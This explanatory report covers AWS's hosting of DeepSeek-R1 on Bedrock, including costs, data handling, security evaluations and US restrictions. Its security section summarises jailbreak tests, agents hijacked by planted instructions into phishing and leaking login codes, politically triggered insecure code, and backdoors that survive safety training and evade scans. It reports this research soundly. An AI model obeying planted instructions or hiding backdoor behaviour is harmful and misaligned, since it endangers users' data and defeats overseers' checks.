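# AWS's hosting of DeepSeek-R1 on Bedrock and the debate over Chinese open models

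## How AWS came to host DeepSeek-R1 and how the hosting works

On January 30, 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, began offering DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese startup DeepSeek had released ten days earlier. Customers use it mainly through Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from many developers, and Amazon SageMaker, which lets customers build, deploy and run machine-learning models on rented machines. DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, also runs R1 itself on servers in China. As of December 2026, American officials, security researchers and cloud companies still disagree about how much safer a Chinese model becomes when an American company runs it, and whether American companies should offer such models at all.

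R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before giving an answer. This helps with mathematics, code and logic. It has 671 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. On the same day, January 20, DeepSeek released a set of smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, according to AWS's launch announcement, published by BigDATAwire as *DeepSeek-R1 models now available on AWS* (2025). DeepSeek made these by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case R1. The distilled versions are existing models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families that have learned some of R1's behavior, and they are much weaker than R1.

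### What open weights allow

R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download the weights and run them, though DeepSeek has kept the training data private. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT license, a permissive software license that lets anyone copy, change, use and sell the material without paying royalties, as long as they keep the copyright notice.

A cloud company can therefore download the files from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, load them onto its own machines and charge customers to use them. It can do this without DeepSeek's agreement, help or knowledge. The weights are long tables of numbers, so the host needs separate software, such as the widely used open-source tool vLLM, to generate answers from them. Because the host chooses that software and controls the network around it, the hosted copy has no built-in connection to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek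 cannot read its traffic, update it or switch it off.

### The launches

On January 29, Microsoft added R1 to Azure AI Foundry, its catalog of more than 1,800 models, and to GitHub, its site for software developers. AWS followed a day later with four ways to run R1 or its distilled versions. On March 10, AWS added a fully managed R1 model, which it runs for all customers so they can call it without renting or configuring a machine.

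That day, in *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), AWS called itself "the first cloud service provider" to deliver R1 as "a fully managed, generally available model". The claim seems to depend on the words "generally available", because Microsoft's launch post, *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog*, had already offered R1 through a serverless endpoint, an address that customers call without managing a machine.

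AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock* reports that "thousands of customers" had deployed DeepSeek-R1 models in Bedrock since January 30. A companion post from Amazon adds that those customers had used Custom Model Import, the Bedrock route for the distilled versions. The figure therefore probably counts companies running Llama models that imitate R1, and few or none running the 671-billion-parameter model. AWS did not say how many customers were only trying the models.

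### The five AWS routes

The routes differ mostly in how much of the work AWS does.

AWS supplies the R1 weights through Bedrock Marketplace, a catalog of more than 100 models. The customer subscribes, chooses the type and number of machines, and gets a private endpoint that AWS keeps running. AWS charges by the hour for the machines and nothing for the model, so an idle endpoint costs as much as a busy one. Amazon calls this self-managed infrastructure because the customer chooses the deployment's size and its network and encryption settings.

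SageMaker JumpStart has a similar catalog, and AWS again supplies the weights and charges by the machine-hour. It suits teams that want to adapt a model or monitor its logs closely. The model runs inside the customer's virtual private cloud, an isolated part of AWS's network whose traffic rules the customer sets.

Customers supply the model weights when they use Bedrock Custom Model Import, which AWS offered at launch for the distilled Llama versions of DeepSeek-R1. The customer downloads a model, trains it further if desired, puts it in AWS storage and imports it. AWS then chooses and runs the machines. AWS bills for active copies of the model in five-minute windows, and this charge stops when nobody uses the model. AWS's August 2026 price list, *Amazon Bedrock*, gives a price of $0.05718 a minute for one "custom model unit" in Virginia and Oregon. AWS estimates that a 70-billion-parameter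 Llama 3.1 model needs eight units, which would cost about $27 per hour of continuous use, plus $15.60 a month for storage.

Customers can also run a distilled version themselves on a machine with Amazon-designed Trainium chips, rented through Amazon EC2, AWS's computer-rental service. They download the model from Hugging Face, install vLLM and manage the software themselves. AWS suggested the trn1.32xlarge, a machine with 16 Trainium chips. Reserving the machine cost $9.532 an hour in the summer of 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

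In the fully managed version, AWS supplies the weights of the full R1 and runs the machines, which customers share. Customers pay by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Of the hosting options, this one is the most like using DeepSeek's own programming interface, because the customer sends text and gets text back.

DeepSeek receives no prompts or answers on any route. AWS promised at launch not to share customer data with model providers or use it to improve the models, and this promise covered every model on Bedrock and SageMaker. On the EC2 machine, the customer operates the software, so what happens to the data depends largely on the customer's setup. For Bedrock Marketplace and the managed version, AWS also cuts the software around the model off from outside networks so that it cannot send customer data out, according to *Implementing DeepSeek AI model restrictions across your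 AWS organization*, an article on AWS's support site, re:Post.

The same article is mostly a guide for companies that want to bar their staff from using DeepSeek. An administrator can write a rule that blocks DeepSeek models in Bedrock and SageMaker across a whole organization. Such rules do not block imported models or models on EC2 machines, presumably because those weights are the customer's own files and are not listed under DeepSeek in AWS's catalog.

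### Where a prompt goes

When users send a confidential contract through DeepSeek's own app, website or programming interface to get a summary, the text goes to DeepSeek, which generates the answer on its own machines. The privacy policy that DeepSeek (2026) last updated on February 10 says the Hangzhou company will "directly collect, process and store" personal data in China, including what users type, their IP addresses and their device identifiers. DeepSeek may use this data to train and improve its models, and may give data to law enforcement and other public authorities. It keeps account data and inputs for as long as the user has an account. Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's terms already provided for storage in China in January 2025.

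If the employer has built a tool on the managed version in Bedrock, the tool encrypts the contract and sends it to an AWS address in, say, Northern Virginia. Bedrock may process it there or pass it to Ohio or Oregon, the other two AWS Regions (groups of data centers) that serve R1. The model runs in what AWS calls a model deployment account. AWS keeps one account per model developer in each Region, copies the developer's model into it, and runs the model there. "Model providers don't have any access to those accounts," according to AWS documentation that a user quoted on AWS re:Post. Bedrock then returns the summary to the tool, and any lasting record is normally one the employer chose to keep.

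AWS retains prompts for some models, but not for R1. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the models with retention as most OpenAI models, for which AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days, and two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for which it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. A customer who wants a guarantee against retention can set an account's retention mode to "none". AWS then writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage, and Bedrock rejects calls to any model that requires retention.

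AWS has changed its wording on sharing data with model developers. Its marketing page on Bedrock security says the service "never shares your data with model providers". In the current version of *Data retention*, a page in its technical documentation, AWS limits the claim to the present, saying Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today". An earlier version of that page described a setting under which Bedrock could "retain and share your inference data with model providers per their requirements", and AWS then required that setting for certain models. The setting still exists under the label "legacy", but AWS now says that turning it on does not share any data.

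This history matters less for R1 because the setting served developers that attach conditions to the use of their models, and DeepSeek gave up most of its power to set conditions when it published the weights under the MIT license. Still, the word "today" is AWS's own, and this account of the data's path relies entirely on AWS's description of its systems. A customer who needs more certainty can run the weights on its own machine.

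### What one copy of R1 costs to run

Most customers would rather pay by the token because R1 is so large. DeepSeek published the weights at one byte per parameter, so the model's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes. R1 has a mixture-of-experts design that uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token, but all of them have to be in fast memory because the selection changes from token to token. Eight Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes each, hold 640 gigabytes, which is slightly too little.

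In its instructions for the full model, AWS therefore specifies a bigger machine, the ml.p5e.48xlarge, according to the summary in AWS News' *DeepSeek-R1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock Marketplace and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2025). It has eight Nvidia H200 chips with a total of 1,128 gigabytes of memory, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI announces availability of P5e and G6e instances for Inference* (2024). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 671 gigabytes, which leaves 457 gigabytes for the text of requests in progress. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need 1,342 gigabytes and would not fit.

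In May 2026 this machine cost $72.795 an hour on SageMaker in Ohio, according to the price tracker CloudPrice's *ml.p5e.48xlarge*, or about $53,000 for a month of continuous use. The managed version cost $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens on AWS's August 2026 price list. These R1 prices come from a worked example, since the main DeepSeek table has only later models. They may be out of date, because another example on the page uses a Custom Model Import rate that no longer matches the table above it.

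On these figures, AWS's example request, with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, costs $0.0081. The hourly price of the machine would pay for about 9,000 such requests, or two and a half every second. The private machine is cheaper than paying by the token only above that volume, and only if it can handle the load. Longer outputs lower the break-even point, and AWS charges for R1's reasoning steps as output. If the model writes 5,000 tokens per request, the break-even point falls to about 2,450 requests an hour.

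Customers who reserve the same hardware on EC2 and install the software themselves pay less, $47.76 an hour from July 1, 2026. AWS had just raised its reservation prices by about 20%, the second increase of the year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026).

### R1's retirement and the Chinese models that followed

AWS plans to withdraw the managed R1 on March 30, 2027, according to a newer copy of its model card, *DeepSeek-R1*, and the retirement table in its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Two earlier dates on the card are minimums, based on AWS's policy of keeping a model for at least 12 months after launch. An older copy gives the end date as "No sooner than 3/10/2026", exactly a year after AWS's managed launch. The equivalent line in the newer copy has January 20, 2026, exactly a year after DeepSeek's own release.

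R1 has had "Legacy" status since September 30, 2026. New customers can no longer start using it, and existing ones may lose access after 15 days without activity. Requests to the managed model will fail after March 30, and the price may rise before then. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them.

AWS gave the same two dates to many older open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4, Google's Gemma 3 and several from the French company Mistral, so the withdrawal does not look like a judgment on Chinese models.

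AWS has added many other Chinese models to Bedrock since R1. In September 2025 it added DeepSeek-V3.1, which can answer with or without written-out reasoning (*DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock*). By August 2026 its price list also included DeepSeek-V3.2, a range of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Kimi K2 Thinking and K2.5 from Moonshot AI, MiniMax M2, M2.1 and M2.5, and GLM 4.7 and GLM 5 from Z.AI. AWS will retire some of these, including V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM 4.7, on the same day as R1. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM 5 have no retirement date in AWS's table.

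## Security risks that US hosting removes and those that remain in the model

When AWS runs R1, the customer's data no longer goes to DeepSeek, which removes the security objections to the company's own service. Objections to the model itself remain, because its weights are the same on any machine and it still behaves as DeepSeek trained it to. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, has argued that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, according to Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*. That argument answers the worry about data going to China well, but it doesn't address worries about what R1 writes.

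| Risk | Where it lies | Effect of using a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| User data stored in China | DeepSeek's service | Removes it |
| Chinese state access to that data | DeepSeek's service | Removes it |
| Flaws in DeepSeek's app and servers | DeepSeek's service | Removes it |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Weights | Reduces it, if filters are on |
| Obedience to instructions planted in an agent's input | Weights | Reduces it, if filters are on |
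| Political censorship | Weights, and possibly filters on the service | Removes only the service's filters |
| Insecure code | Weights | Leaves it unchanged |
| Possible backdoors | Weights | Leaves them in place, but limits what they could do |

### DeepSeek's own service

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to cooperate with state intelligence work, so DeepSeek may be unable to refuse a request for the user data it stores in China. DeepSeek does not receive data from people who use the model through Bedrock, so it cannot hand that data over.

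DeepSeek's service has also had ordinary security flaws. According to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025), the security company Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database in January 2025, and DeepSeek fixed it before Wiz published its findings. VentureBeat noted that another security company, NowSecure, found vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Requests to Bedrock do not pass through that database or app.

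In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report that made charges against both DeepSeek's service and its model. According to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*, the committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. This charge concerns DeepSeek's own service, so a US-hosted copy of the model avoids the problem.

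The committee also found that DeepSeek covertly manipulates its results to fit party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. This accusation also applies to hosted copies, because the committee attributed the manipulation to the model. In a passage quoted by the advocacy group AMAC, it said the app "relies on a model that covertly censors and manipulates information".

The committee's remaining charges concern how DeepSeek built its models. It thought DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation, and said the company had tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some under export restrictions (The Washington Times, 2025). US hosting does not affect these charges, and they involve no risk to customers' data.

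### Harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with crimes or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past that training. Researchers usually report a jailbreak's success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it works.

In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking program against R1 and several other models, using 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviors. They set each model's randomness to zero so that others could repeat the test, and people helped check the results. The program succeeded on all 50 requests with R1. Its success rate was 96% with Meta's Llama 3.1 and 26% with OpenAI's o1-preview, as Futurism reported, and 36% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful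 prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened R1's safety. This is doubtful, because Meta trained Llama 3.1 differently and it did almost as badly, refusing only two more of the 50 requests than R1.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran a broader test. It compared three DeepSeek models (the original R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025. NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model.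 AWS launched its managed R1 before that update came out, so the version on Bedrock is probably no harder to jailbreak than R1-0528.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights on machines it controlled instead of using DeepSeek's service. Its results therefore describe the same kind of files that AWS hosts, but they do not describe AWS's service exactly, because a host can add filters. CAISI used the same method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and cautioned that tests of third-party cloud services might give different results, especially on security.

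Success rates depend on the requests and the attack, so they are only useful for comparing models within one test. The security company Enkrypt AI, for example, got harmful content from DeepSeek in 45% of its tests, Axios reported. Cisco's own researchers have since warned against relying on a single success rate. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested models with single prompts and over several turns of conversation, and the models ranked differently on the combined results than on either test alone.

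Newer DeepSeek models have the same weakness. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI made directly, but that their jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The researchers used DeepSeek's own API, so the results reflect any protection DeepSeek had added there. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of the same model reported on capability and cost but not security.

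A company that builds a public chatbot on a hosted copy can reduce this risk with filters. Hosting makes little difference to someone who wants to misuse R1, because they can download the weights and train the model not to refuse.

### Instructions planted in an agent's input

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read email or run commands. If an attacker hides an instruction in an email and the agent follows it, the attacker has hijacked the agent. For many businesses this is a bigger risk than jailbreaking, because it can happen when the user has done nothing wrong and the agent may have access to passwords and files.

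In the NIST evaluation, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Ticong reported that the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

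American models can also be hijacked. CAISI and its partners analyzed a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Some Chinese models are also much harder to hijack than R1. In July 2026 CAISI reported that none of the 31 public attacks it tried hijacked Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Under automated attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

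AWS's isolation of the model does not help much with agents, because an agent's tools usually run in the customer's own systems with whatever permissions the customer has given them. A customer can limit the damage by keeping those permissions narrow and requiring a person to approve risky actions.

### Political censorship

In the NIST evaluation, DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, though the absolute rates were lower than this may suggest. Ticong reports that on one set of questions, V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

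R1's censorship is at least partly in the weights. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike ran the full R1 without outside filters and asked it to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused in 45% of cases, often after writing a detailed plan in its reasoning and then giving a one-line refusal. A hosted copy omits any filters DeepSeek runs on its own service but keeps this behavior.

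Censorship can also vary with the language of the prompt. CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

Further training can remove some of the censorship. The San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. It tested both models on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the new model did not inherit the censorship. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship did not carry over.

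### Insecure code

CrowdStrike mainly tested whether political subjects make R1's code less secure. It wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as web development and cryptography, and put each of 121 short instructions before every task. The instructions said whom the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and had no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike sent each of the resulting 6,050 prompts five times, for a total of 30,250 per model. Another language model scored the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code when checked against a person's scores for 85 answers.

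R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction named no customer or place, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50%. The difference is about eight percentage points, or about 20 answers, because each version of the instruction had 250 prompts. With 121 versions, a gap of that size could sometimes appear by chance. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all made the code significantly less secure.

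In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working site with sign-up and administration pages, but the site did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administration page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's website, the flaws were much milder.

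CrowdStrike compared R1 with two unnamed open models from Western companies and with the 70-billion-parameter Llama version distilled from R1. The distilled version showed largely the same biases as R1, and often stronger ones. This matters for AWS because the Llama versions are the ones customers load through Custom Model Import. The result also shows that distillation does not always remove political biases, although it did in CTGT's experiment.

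*DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the policy institute FDD, raised the possibility of deliberate sabotage. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that political training might have taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this association had spread to its coding. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause, but its explanation fits the results better, because some of the bad code did not run and so would have been ineffective as sabotage.

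Most American companies will rarely mention Tibet or Falun Gong in a coding prompt, so the 19% rate probably matters more to them. US hosting does not change that rate.

### Backdoors

A model would have a backdoor if its developer deliberately trained it to write faulty code when a certain phrase appears. It would act normally otherwise, so testers who do not know the phrase could run thousands of prompts without seeing anything wrong. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts that Anthropic built models like this for research and found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behavior.

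An attacker could hide malware in the model's files that runs when a host loads the model. Standard security scans can look for this malware, but a backdoor is part of the weights and contains no separate code for them to find.

Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in R1's weights. The security company HiddenLayer examined R1 and found no evidence of country-specific backdoors, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*. In August 2026 the news site Rest of World reported that nobody had publicly documented one in any major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' summary, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). These reports are limited evidence that no backdoor exists, because a good one would be hard to find.

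Microsoft has built a scanner that checks a model's weights for signs of a backdoor. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to reveal pieces of the data used to plant the backdoor, including parts of the trigger phrase. Microsoft reported few false alarms in tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the full R1 is about 48 times as large as the biggest of these. The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and has more trouble with backdoors that produce varied output, such as insecure code. It also needs the model files, so customers who only use R1 through AWS's managed service cannot scan AWS's copy, though they could scan the public weights.

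In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee warned that Chinese models' behavior and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The same is true of any model with a well-hidden backdoor, whatever country it comes from. The warning is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that R1 has a backdoor.

Hosting limits what a backdoor could do. A model only produces text and cannot open a network connection by itself. In an isolated hosted copy, a backdoor could do harm only through how its output is used, for example if someone runs faulty code the model wrote or gives it tools that can send data out. A company that uses R1 to summarize documents for its staff therefore takes less risk than one that lets R1 change its software without review.

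### What guardrails can catch

Guardrails check the text that goes into and comes out of a model. Microsoft turns them on by default for R1 on Azure, though customers can opt out, and AWS offers Bedrock Guardrails. Guardrails work best when the text itself looks harmful, such as a request for malware or an answer that gives instructions for violence. A week after adding R1, Microsoft explained that its filters can also block some planted instructions as they arrive.

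Filters may account for part of the gap between Chinese and American models in some tests. In its July 2026 security tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models without added filters. A host that adds good filters could narrow the gap.

Subtly faulty code is much harder to catch with a filter for harmful content. The Uyghur website failed because R1 had left out a login check, and the code contained nothing the filter would recognize. Someone has to know what the program should do and test whether it does it, so code review and security testing are better suited to finding such flaws. Companies need both for code from any model. A backdoor is even harder to catch, because the trigger may be an ordinary phrase and the output may look normal. A slanted political answer will usually get past a filter too, unless the customer has written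 a rule for that subject.

### The cloud companies' own tests

When Microsoft added R1 to Azure in January 2025, it said the model had "undergone rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Microsoft gave no scores or findings in the announcement and did not say whether the model had passed. Within days, Cisco reported that its own attacks on R1 had succeeded 100% of the time.

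Microsoft was more candid in June, when it added R1-0528. It again said that the model had been through its safety evaluations, but advised customers to use its content filter and run their own independent evaluations, because researchers had found the model "scoring lower than other models" on safety and jailbreak tests, and about level with the original R1 (Moneypenny, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*). Microsoft was therefore acknowledging that the original R1, which it had introduced while citing rigorous testing, also scored poorly.

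Microsoft's statements cover Azure and are not evidence of what AWS tested. CrowdStrike recommended that companies using models to write code or run agents test each model thoroughly in the setting where it will work, because general-purpose public benchmarks are not enough.

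## US government restrictions and whether they reach a copy hosted by AWS

As of December 2026, AWS may sell R1 to private American companies, and they may use it. The US restrictions on DeepSeek bind government bodies and some of their contractors. Whether a restriction reaches a hosted copy depends mostly on its wording. Some restrictions apply to an app, others apply to DeepSeek's products, and one act of Congress applies to any AI that DeepSeek developed, including the weights wherever they run.

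| Restriction | Date | Who must follow it | Does it reach R1 on Bedrock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans by the Navy, NASA, the House and the Commerce Department | January to March 2025 | Their own staff | Depends on the wording |
| Bans by Texas, New York and Virginia | January and February 2025 | Mainly state employees | Unclear |
| Section 6604 of the defense authorization act | December 2025 | Intelligence agencies and those who run systems for them | Probably not |
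| Section 1532 of the same act | December 2025 | The Defense Department and its contractors | Yes |
| Homeland Security Order 2026-01 | July 24, 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | Probably |
| General Services Administration contract clause | October 19, 2026 | Companies that sell AI to the government | Probably |

### The bans of early 2025

The first bans came within days of R1's release, when DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's download chart. On January 24, 2025, the Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's AI for work or privately, citing the model's origin among its concerns. On January 30, the House of Representatives' administrative office barred congressional staff from using DeepSeek for official work. NASA issued a ban the next day, and the Commerce Department had one by March. None of the four needed a new law, because each was using its ordinary control over its own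 staff and equipment.

NASA barred DeepSeek's products and services from its data, devices and networks. Read literally, this ban covers a copy of R1 hosted by AWS, because R1 is a DeepSeek product. But NASA's stated reason was that DeepSeek's servers are outside the United States, and Bedrock's are not. The Commerce Department told staff not to download, view or open apps and websites related to DeepSeek. That ban probably doesn't cover the hosted copy, because a programmer who calls R1 through an AWS address opens no DeepSeek app or website.

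Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices on January 31, New York on February 10, and Virginia on February 11. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), the Virginia governor's executive order bars state employees and contract employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices. It also bars companies under contract with the state from doing so on equipment the state owns or leases, and bars anyone from doing so over the state's wireless networks.

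"DeepSeek's AI" could mean the app or the model, and the governor's reasons do not settle which. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* lists them as possible Chinese government access to user data, unencrypted data transmission, vulnerability to jailbreaking and a failure to block harmful prompts. The first two concern DeepSeek's own service, and the last two the model.

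Most of the federal bans now matter less because later federal rules cover the same agencies. NASA and the Commerce Department, as civilian agencies, must now follow the Homeland Security order, and section 1532 covers the Navy. Neither rule applies to the House, which is part of Congress, so its own ban still matters.

### Sections 1532 and 6604

In December 2025, President Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The act contains two restrictions on DeepSeek, each with a different definition of what it covers.

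Section 1532 requires the Defense Department to keep "covered" artificial intelligence off its systems and devices and to remove any already there. Covered AI includes AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, and successors to that AI. The section also addresses AI from other companies with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Contractors may not use covered AI in performing a defense contract. The department can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as research and testing or mission-critical work.

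This definition depends on who developed the AI, so it covers the copy of R1 on Bedrock, which AWS runs but DeepSeek developed. The distilled Llama versions probably meet it too, because DeepSeek did the later training.

Models that other companies derive from DeepSeek's are harder to classify. CTGT, for example, developed its financial model from DeepSeek's outputs, and if it started from another company's model, the result contains none of DeepSeek's weights. A contractor would have to argue that the model is neither DeepSeek's AI nor a successor to it. An American company that took R1's weights and trained them a little further would have a weaker argument.

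Section 6604 applies to the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those run by contractors. It covers the DeepSeek application and successor applications or services from High Flyer or companies it owns. Congress seems to have taken this definition from an earlier bill, S. 765, which Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* summarizes in nearly the same terms. AWS developed and provides Bedrock, so the definition probably does not cover R1 there. A lawyer could argue that it does because DeepSeek developed R1, but "application or service" is an odd description of a set of weights.

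The narrower ban therefore protects some of the government's most sensitive systems. Several large intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Defense Department and must also follow section 1532, which makes the gap smaller in practice. The CIA is not part of the department.

### The Homeland Security order

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that law, an interagency council studies whether a supplier threatens national security and can recommend keeping its products out of government. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), DHS can then act on the recommendation for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defense agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence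 for intelligence agencies.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 after reviewing the council's recommendation and evidence. The order is dated July 24, 2026, but DHS did not publish it in the Federal Register until October 20. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), it binds federal civilian agencies, except for their national security systems and those that hold their most closely restricted intelligence.

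Agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. This ban covers approved-product lists and online marketplaces as well as individual purchases. Agencies must also immediately remove DeepSeek's products from their systems or ask for an exception. The removal duty extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

To get an exception, an agency must write within 60 days of the order's issuance, give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and describe other ways of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides. Bot Mutiny noted that DHS does not explain how to count the 60 days. Counted from July 24, the deadline was September 22, four weeks before the order became public. Counted from publication, it is December 19. The July date fits the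 word "issuance" better, and agencies may have received the order then.

Most of the risks DHS describes come from DeepSeek's own service: its servers in China, the personal information it collects when people open accounts, the sensitive data government employees might type into its apps, and flaws in its iPhone app. None of these risks applies to R1 on Bedrock. DHS also encourages agencies to monitor their traffic and control data leaving their networks until they have removed DeepSeek. These measures also mostly protect against DeepSeek's service.

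One risk DHS identified does apply to a copy hosted by AWS: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." DHS describes this as a possibility, and no backdoor in R1 has been publicly documented.

China objected through Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who criticized "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing technology and trade. Mao also promised to protect Chinese companies' rights, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny quotes. The report included no statement from DeepSeek.

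### What "DeepSeek implementations" could mean

DHS's answer on Bedrock depends on the meaning of two words, which Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the order does not define. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an editorial from an automated news site, points out in its headline that the order never mentions "weights". Agencies and contractors therefore have to choose among several interpretations.

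On a narrow reading, "implementation" means a connection to DeepSeek's own service. An agency would have to remove a chatbot that sends questions to DeepSeek's API, but could keep one that calls R1 on Bedrock. This reading fits most of the risks DHS lists, but it is hard to reconcile with the warning about the models themselves, and it would let agencies run weights that DHS thinks might contain malware.

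A broader reading covers any product that runs a DeepSeek model, whoever hosts it. This reading is more natural because software developers commonly call a working copy of a system an "implementation". DHS also seems to have known that other companies host the models, since in Bot Mutiny's account it linked the collection of account data specifically to "DeepSeek-hosted instances". Whatever the third-party phrase means, agencies must also remove DeepSeek's own products, and R1 is the best known of them. An agency that wanted to keep R1 on Bedrock would have to make what looks like a weak argument, that AWS's copy is neither DeepSeek's product nor a service developed with it.

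Read literally, "developed using" a DeepSeek implementation could cover even software that contains no AI, such as an accounting program that a contractor's programmer wrote partly with R1. DHS probably did not mean this, because agencies would have to find out which tools programmers had used on every piece of software the agencies run. Even the middle reading is hard to enforce. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking third-party implementations as a major challenge. A vendor can offer R1 under its own brand, and the agency may see only the vendor's name.

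Bedrock is unlikely to count as a banned service merely because it offers DeepSeek's models. An agency can block those models with an organization-wide AWS rule and keep using Bedrock for others, though it would have to look for imported distilled versions separately.

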